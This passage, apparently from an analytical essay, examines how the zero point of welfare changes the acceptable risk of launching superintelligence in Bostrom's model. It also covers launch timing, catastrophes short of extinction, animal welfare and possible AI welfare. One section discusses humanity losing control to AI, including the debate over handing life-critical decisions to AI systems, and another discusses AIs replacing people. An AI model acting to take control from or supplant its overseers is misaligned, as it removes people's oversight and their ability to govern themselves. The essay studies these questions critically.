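| 7 | infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With no gain in years, the formula gives the same results as the opening gamble. Moving the zero from 0 to 5 cuts the minimum acceptable chance of survival by 36% in every column. With 60 years, this minimum falls from 52% to 33%. With 1,400 years, it falls from 2.2% to 1.4%, so the acceptable risk rises by less than one percentage point. The zero therefore seems unimportant in Bostrom's main case only because 35 times as many years already justify almost any risk. It matters a great deal in the other columns, which are more relevant to readers who doubt that AI will deliver such long lives.

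The larger quality ratios also depend on where the zero is. For someone now at 7, life can become twice as good without going past 10 only if the zero is at 4 or above, and ten times as good only if it is at about 6.7 or above. With the zero at 2, a 10 is only 1.6 times as good as a 7. Life after superintelligence might be better than anything people now mean by a 10, but surveys can't measure how much better. A health scale leaves even less room for improvement. Adults in England average 0.891 on the new UK value set, so curing every illness would multiply quality by only 1.12, and with 20 extra years the tolerated risk would be 41%.

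### Lives below zero

Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive, which is a view about where the zero lies. If the zero is at 5, someone now at 3 has a weight of −2. If a successful launch would take them to 9, the formula gives a tolerated risk of 101% when their life expectancy after launch is 1,400 years, and 133% when it is 60, so even certain death would be better than the status quo.

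If both weights are negative, the inequality must be reversed, because deriving it involves dividing by a negative number. Suppose success would take this person only from 3 to 4, so the weights are −2 and −1. By the unreversed formula, they should accept any risk of death below 94%. But 40 years at −2 total −80, while 1,400 years at −1 total −1,400, so the launch is better for them only if the risk of death is above 94%.

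When lives are very long, the exact position of the zero is unimportant for people far above it but decisive for people close to it. If the zero is at 5, a future of 1,400 years at a welfare level of 5.1 is worth 140, while 1,400 years at 4.9 is worth −140. People could presumably choose to end lives below the zero early, which would limit the loss.

The assumption of positive weights probably holds for most people now alive. The survey estimates based on death or non-existence put 4% to 20% of the world's population below zero, depending on the question. For those people, a model with positive weights counts death as a loss when it would be a relief. If the zero point were 5, this would apply to almost half of humanity.

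### Who has less to lose

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch than people who are comfortable and secure, so they should generally want it earlier. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who simply adds up everyone's life-years.

The following example shows how this claim depends on the zero. Half the population has a welfare level of 3 and the other half has 7. Success would raise everyone to 9 and extend their remaining lives from 40 years to 60. The last column counts the worse-off half twice.

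| Zero point | Tolerated risk for people at 3 | For people at 7 | For everyone, counted equally | With double weight on people at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 48% | 63% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 52% | 71% | 78% |
| 5 | death beats the status quo | 67% | 100% | extinction beats the status quo |

The worse off tolerate more risk in every row, so Bostrom is right about the direction of the effect. But with the zero at 5, the lives at 3 and the lives at 7 cancel out, and giving priority to the worse off makes the total negative. The principle then implies that everyone should be killed, including the people with bad lives it was meant to help. Prioritarians who want to use this argument have a strong reason to put the zero low, where the extra weight makes only a modest difference.

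The argument depends much less on the zero point for old people, because they have less time left. At constant quality of life, someone who expects to live five more years, or 25 if the launch succeeds, would tolerate a risk of up to 1 − 5/25, or 80%, compared with 33% for the average person.

Bostrom considers an objection to valuing such years, the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. On this view, the 1,400 years are worth no more than 40 to a 30-year-old who would reach 70 anyway, so the tolerated risk drops to between 22% and 50%, depending on whether the zero point is at 0 or 5. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unappealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites the hospital patients studied by Tsevat and colleagues, most of whom would give up little or no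 time for better health. Their reluctance is good evidence against the full cup view, but it also counts against the idea that sick people have little quality of life to lose.

### When to launch

Most of the paper is about when to launch the AI. Delay gives researchers time to make it safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, everyone faces a 2.5% yearly risk of death until the launch, while the risk of catastrophe shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The next table shows the best delay for three levels of initial risk if the risk of catastrophe shrinks by 10% a year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

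| Assumption added | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Short delays are best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is zero if the risk shrinks by 1% a year, because waiting lowers the risk too little to be worthwhile. If the risk shrinks by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

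In the first three rows, the best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to a threshold:

threshold = T × (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r).

Here T is the tolerated risk for launching now rather than never, ρ is the discount rate and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.105 for 10% a year). The zero affects the launch date only through T. Without discounting, T is close to 100% wherever the zero is, so moving the zero barely changes the delay. For the rise from 7 to 9 and an initial risk of 50%, moving the zero from 0 to 5 shortens the delay from 9.3 to 9.2 years.

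Discounting makes the zero point matter again, even when people stand to gain 1,400 years of life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18 years, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33. For the same rise in quality, T is 57% with the zero at 0 and 72% with it at 5. Moving the zero from 0 to 5 also shortens the best delay from 9.0 years to 6.7. With the zero at 7, people's present lives are worth nothing to them, but they should still wait 3.6 years because waiting improves their chance of reaching the good future.

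Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the AI is built, when researchers can study the real system, and then to slow down. In one scenario, where the AI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the AI is ready. If society could also speed up development, it should build the AI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Better medicine without superintelligence would favour longer delays, because fewer people would die while waiting.

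### Diminishing returns to years of life

Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, yet in a model that only adds up life-years, the toss is exactly as good as keeping their current lifespan. To represent this reluctance, Bostrom applies the CRRA function to x, a person's total remaining discounted QALYs, instead of to consumption. For γ below 1, utility is then proportional to x^(1 − γ), and γ describes how quickly additional years of life lose value. Bostrom mainly uses a γ of 0.26, with 0.15 and 0.35 as alternatives, all taken from studies of how people value different lengths of life. At 0.26, a doubled lifespan is worth 2^0.74, or 1.67, times as much, so people should reject the coin toss but accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 1/1.67, or 40%. With equal quality of life and no discounting, the tolerated risk is lower than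 when life-years are simply added up. It falls from 97% to 93% if success brings 1,400 years, and from 33% to 26% if it brings 60.

Every value of γ that Bostrom uses is below 1, and the model depends on this. Someone who dies at launch has an x of 0, which gives a utility of 0 when γ is below 1. When γ is 1 or more, utility falls to minus infinity as x approaches 0, just as it does for consumption. Immediate death would then be infinitely bad, and no number of extra years could justify any risk of it, even one as small as the risk of crossing a road.

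The infinity appears only because the count of years starts today. Suppose x also includes the 33 years that an average person has already lived, and ignore discounting and changes in quality. Death now leaves x at 33, the status quo leads to 73 and a successful launch leads to 1,433. When γ is 1, the tolerated risk is

(log 1,433 − log 73) / (log 1,433 − log 33) = 2.98 / 3.77 = 79%.

When γ is 2, the tolerated risk is 44%. Bostrom motivates the function by observing that ten more years seem more valuable in a life of 30 years than in one of 1,390. This seems to compare whole lives, which would be a reason to include past years. When γ is 0.26, including them makes little difference, raising the tolerated risk only from 93% to 95%.

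The function also can't represent a life below zero, because a negative number raised to the power 0.74 is not a real number. Bostrom checks the results with an exponential (CARA) function, which is finite at zero and works below it. This function gives broadly similar launch dates, though the CRRA function usually fits better in studies of how people value lifespan.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper counts only people now alive, and mostly counts their wellbeing instead of their preferences. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. If they refused while thinking only of their own lives, living to 1,000 would be worth at most about 1% more to them than the life they expect now. It seems more likely that they don't believe the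 promise or also care about what else a catastrophe would destroy.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar point, that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He places the preference for the world not to end in a separate analysis of extinction risk. This answer is incomplete, because the people who have that preference are alive today. If their good includes getting what they want, the preference belongs in a person-affecting calculation too.

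We can estimate how strong it would have to be. Suppose the end of humanity is as bad for each living person as losing D years of life, in addition to their own death. If quality of life is the same either way, the launch is better when (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × D is more than 40, so the tolerated risk is 1,360 / (1,400 + D). If D is 40 years, the same as a person's remaining life, the tolerated risk is still 94%. It falls to 10% only if D is 12,200 years, about 300 times a person's remaining life. If success adds only 20 years, the tolerated risk is 20 / (60 + D), which falls to 10% when D is 140 years. Nobody has measured D. In the forum discussion, one side cites falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad, while the other cites long-term climate and nuclear waste policies.

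A much weaker concern for the future could still change the best launch date. If the initial risk is 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, with no discounting, the best date for present people is in 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Launching then gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of this for later generations, as another commenter suggests, they could wait 19.6 years and launch at a risk of 6%.

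The objection about distribution starts from a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The simplest model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider it better, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answers that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing a risky technology. Egalitarians could also prefer the gamble because everyone shares the same fate. These replies are fair, but they rely on considerations the formula leaves out, so they also weaken its support for a risky launch.

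Häggström suspects that Bostrom, when challenged, will disown the conclusions by saying they only show where one perspective leads. The paper does state that it doesn't imply support for any particular policy. In the forum discussion, Bostrom adds that the person-affecting view is not one to endorse all things considered, but could be part of a more complex view.

Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When a commenter said the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever makes it. But a surgeon operates on one patient, while a launch would affect everyone. In the example where half the population is at 3 and half at 7, with the zero point at 2 and 20 extra years, adding up everyone's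 welfare would justify a 70% risk of extinction. The people at 7 would tolerate only a 52% risk, so half the population should refuse.

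## Catastrophes that are not the end of all welfare

Bostrom's formula gives catastrophe a value of zero because it assumes that everyone dies, and most models of AI make the same assumption. But people could survive a catastrophe and live worse lives, or even lives worse than death. They could also die out while animals or AI systems survived. Each of these cases requires a value other than zero, which can greatly change the tolerated risk.

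### Surviving without control

If everyone survives the catastrophe, the tolerated risk doesn't depend on where the zero point is set, as in the earlier example of a technology that might leave everyone at 3. If the gamble that could take people from 7 to 9 might instead leave them at 4, the tolerated risk is 2 / (9 − 4), or 40%, compared with 22% if everyone died and death counted as 0.

Losing control to AI could be a catastrophe that does not end all welfare, but people disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe at all. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a dispute among AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI once it far surpasses them. Supporters of this view argue that if AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing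 to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Amodei has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

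Someone who cares only about health and contentment might put life under a benevolent AI at 8, which is better than the status quo, so the gamble has no bad outcome. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good life might put it at 3, and would tolerate a 33% risk. Surveys taken afterwards might not settle the matter because, as Forethought points out, future people could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that mediocre circumstances satisfy them.

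In their 2025 essays, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each measured from 0 to 1 and each at 0.9. Their product is 0.59. If autonomy falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.07, although the average falls only from 0.9 to 0.74. Losing control is then almost as bad as extinction. But multiplying the factors requires a zero point for each one. For autonomy, this is a level so low that the future has no value, however good the other factors are. These zero points are no easier to find than the zero point of welfare.

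The zero point of welfare matters again if the catastrophe kills some people. Suppose half the population dies and the rest live at 4. If death counts as 0, average welfare after the catastrophe is 2 and the tolerated risk is 2/7, or 29%. If death counts as 5, the average is 4.5 and the tolerated risk is 44%. Moving the zero point has about half the effect it had when everyone died. The same figures apply to a catastrophe that is equally likely to kill everyone or to leave everyone at 4.

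We also need a zero to rank the two catastrophes. If a takeover leaves the present generation and ten later ones at a welfare level of 4, the total is 4 + 10 × (4 − q), where q is the critical level for later people. This is 44 if q is 0 and −6 if q is 5. Extinction has a total of 0, so it is better than surviving under the AI if q is 5. In that case, a planner with money for only one kind of protection would spend it on preventing the takeover.

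### Outcomes worse than extinction

Health economists rate some illnesses as worse than being dead, and a whole population could end up in a state that bad or worse. If death is set at 0, a catastrophe that left everyone at −10 would lower the tolerated risk in the same gamble to 2/19, or 10.5%. One that left everyone at −100 would lower it to 2/109, or 1.8%.

Such an outcome can matter even if it is unlikely. If 99 catastrophes in 100 kill everyone and the remaining one leaves everyone at −1,000, the average catastrophe is worth −10 and the tolerated risk is again 10.5%, less than half the figure for extinction alone. Without a limit on how low welfare can go, anyone can push the tolerated risk as close to zero as they like by imagining a worse outcome.

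A lower bound on utility prevents this. On Forethought's scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.5, and a technology would bring about either the best future or the worst possible one, worth −L. The highest acceptable probability of the worst future is then 0.5 / (1 + L).

| Lower bound | Tolerated risk of the worst outcome |
|---|---|
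| 0 (nothing is worse than extinction) | 50% |
| −1 (as far from zero as the upper bound) | 25% |
| −10 | 4.5% |
| −100 | 0.5% |

If the worst outcome is L times as bad as the best is good, replacing extinction with the worst outcome divides the tolerated risk by 1 + L, whatever the status quo is worth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill now thinks the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5% to 10% of what it might be. On that estimate, a gamble that guaranteed the best future if catastrophe were avoided would justify a 90% to 95% risk of extinction. If the worst outcome is exactly as bad as the best is good, the same gamble would justify only a 45% to 48% risk of the worst outcome.

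Symmetric bounds, which treat good and bad alike, are the simplest choice, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more plausible that the worst feasible world is much further from zero than the best one. They argue that enlarging any dystopia or intensifying its suffering could make it twice as bad, so there may be no lower bound. They call the opposite asymmetry, with the upper bound further from zero, entirely implausible. If the bounds were 2 and −1 and we scored goods and bads separately, a world with enough of both would score close to 2 − 1 = 1, even if it contained a million units of suffering for every unit of happiness.

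A distant lower bound also has strange results. There are about 10^22 stars within humanity's eventual reach. Suppose a good society around a single star gets halfway to the upper bound, and a civilisation uses every star well except for one star's worth of suffering. If the bounds are 1 and −1, and goods and bads are scored separately, its goods are worth almost 1 and its bads about −0.5, so the total is about 0.5, half of what was possible. If the lower bound is −10 and the same suffering gets halfway to it, the total is about 1 − 5 = −4. A nearly perfect universe would then be worse than extinction, which is hard to believe unless one already thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering.

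Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the bound avoids this, but it lets tiny differences decide how good a future is. If a future had a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, it would be no better or worse than extinction. Adding one good society around one star would turn that future into what Forethought calls a mostly great future.

*Convergence and Compromise* describes one way an otherwise prosperous future could contain large amounts of suffering. Groups with different values might extort resources from each other by threatening to create things the other side finds terrible. If they carried out enough threats to use up a small but meaningful share of all resources, the future would be worth at most zero on a view that counts goods and bads separately and sets equal limits on how much each can add or subtract. If the limit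 on bads were much larger, the future would probably be worth less than zero, and extinction would be no loss. Forethought is highly uncertain about which view of value is right and doesn't recommend extinction. It concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up some other benefits.

### Animals that outlive us

Forethought counts an outcome as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. Animals could already exist when people disappeared, and their effect on the calculation depends on how human extinction would change their total welfare. If that total rises by d points for each person now alive, and death counts as 0 for people, the tolerated risk in the opening gamble is 2 / (9 − d).

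Suppose the combined welfare of animals is now either 5 or −5 points per person. A successful technology would leave this total unchanged, but the total would double if people vanished and animals took over their land.

| Animal welfare now | Animals die with us | Animals survive and their total doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per person | 14% | 50% |
| −5 per person | 50% | 14% |

Bad animal lives therefore make extinction look better only if the catastrophe ends them too. At −8 per person, a catastrophe that killed all animals would be worth 8, more than the status quo's 7.

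Such totals are easy to reach because there are so many animals. *Reducing existential risks or wild animal suffering?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, cites estimates of 10^17 to 10^19 insects, or at least 12 million per person. If an insect's life counted for a millionth of a point, insects would add or subtract at least 12 points per person. The essay adds that people may be the only hope for wild animals, since people could invent ways to reduce the animals' suffering. But people could also spread that suffering by taking ecosystems to other planets.

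So much depends on whether animals' lives are above or below zero. In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from an evolutionary model that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) found an error in that model. In the corrected version, either suffering or enjoyment could be greater.

In the corrected model, n animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment and failure brings suffering. Natural selection favours the largest possible gap between the two, but both feelings use up an animal's limited resources. When failure is common, many animals bear the cost of suffering, so selection economises on how intense it is. Groff and Ng illustrate this with a logarithmic function, so that an animal that spends C on a feeling experiences it with intensity log(αC + 1). If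 M is the average budget per animal, there is more suffering than enjoyment when

[(αM + 1) × (n + 1) / 2]^(n − 1) > n^n.

In a species where nine animals fail for every one that succeeds, an αM of 1 gives the successful animal 2.30 of enjoyment and each failure 0.105 of suffering, or 0.95 in total, so there is more enjoyment than suffering. If αM is 2, enjoyment rises to 2.71, but each failure brings 0.51 of suffering, or 4.60 in total, so there is more suffering than enjoyment. A higher α means more feeling for the same cost, so this fits what Groff and Ng suggest, that the balance leans further towards suffering in species with more intense experiences.

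The correction removes an argument for pessimism but gives no reason for optimism. In the blog post *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), Groff warns that both models are likely to be deeply flawed, because ecosystems keep changing and it is unclear how to define suffering and enjoyment. The model also assumes that suffering and enjoyment have the same evolutionary cost, which comes close to assuming where the zero point is. The direct evidence is lopsided because animal welfare science has studied negative experiences at the expense of positive ones, according to a review quoted in a Rethink Priorities report.

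### AI systems that might have welfare

AI systems could also survive a human catastrophe, or cause it, and some of them may have welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, considers minds with superhuman happiness. Some of these minds might be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters, beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

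In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. In another paper, he gives an AI version of the Repugnant Conclusion, comparing a billion joyful people with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. He suggests that utilitarianism seems to demand trading the first world for the second.

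With each person at 9, the first world's welfare totals 9 billion. If each AI is at 0.001, the second world's totals 100 billion, so it ranks higher. A critical level of 0.01 reverses the ranking, because each AI then counts as −0.009 and their total is −900 billion. The sign of the AIs' welfare matters just as much. In the opening gamble, a catastrophe that replaced each person with 100,000 AIs at 0.001 would be worth 100 points per person, far better than success. If the AIs were at −0.001, it would be worth −100, and the tolerated risk would be 1.8%. Nobody can measure an AI system's welfare to within a thousandth of a point, or even show that it has any.

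Sibarium (2026), in a hostile article also called *Suicidal Compassion*, names some of the people under suspicion. One is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that near-term AIs "might well be conscious". He compared the risk of mistreating them to the invention of slavery, but added "I'm not saying AI is slavery". These remarks are about how people should treat the AIs they create, and someone can accept the remarks and still think it would be terrible for AIs to replace people. Even a utilitarian who values AI and human welfare equally has reason to fear losing control of AI, because an AI with arbitrary goals has no particular reason to fill the universe with happiness.

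In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration, which could widen the range of AI systems that deserve it. He also takes seriously arguments that extinction would be desirable, but concludes that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

Hendrycks's solution is eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how similar they are to us. The total amount of concern is fixed, so a vast population of barely happy strangers takes concern away from happier people and makes the outcome worse. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critique on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, objects that in a world of extremely miserable people, the theory would favour adding many more who are slightly less miserable. Hendrycks's illustrative figures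 also imply that each of us should count our own interests about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's. The critique adds that the Repugnant Conclusion is only a claim about which of two worlds is better, not about whether anyone should replace one with the other.

### Whether to count them in policy

The best reason for leaving animals and AI systems out of a policy calculation is that they could be numerous enough to outweigh everything else, and we don't know whether their welfare is positive or negative. The result would then depend almost entirely on the analyst's guess about insects or software. Governments also act on behalf of citizens, who could reasonably object to being put at risk for the sake of beings that don't yet exist.

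Companies would also have an incentive to exploit the calculation by designing AIs that score well. The forum essay on wild animals proposes that individuals choose their own critical levels. A commenter replies that a being with welfare of 5 and a critical level of 0 would add 5 to the total, while one with welfare of −5 and a critical level of 10 would subtract 15, so three of the first kind would offset one of the second. The commenter expects people who choose the features of their descendants to favour beings with low critical levels. An AI developer could likewise design AIs with low critical levels, then claim that their welfare outweighs the risk to everyone else.

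But leaving these beings out amounts to assuming that a catastrophe would not change their welfare, which is also a guess. The groups that governments ignore may be the ones least able to object. Forethought observes that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't organise or strike. Developers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude, however bad it was for them.

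The case for exclusion is strongest when the welfare of future AIs would compensate for killing people. It is much weaker for harm to animals that already exist, or to AIs that a policy would bring into a life of suffering. An analyst could handle both cases by calculating the tolerated risk for people alone, then reporting how large the effect on other beings would have to be to change the decision. In the opening gamble, a 30% risk of extinction is too high if only people count. It becomes acceptable if extinction would raise the welfare of other beings by at least 2.3 points per person, since 2 / (9 − 2.33) is 30%. A 10% risk is acceptable for people alone, but becomes too high if extinction would lower the welfare of other beings by more than 11 points per person.
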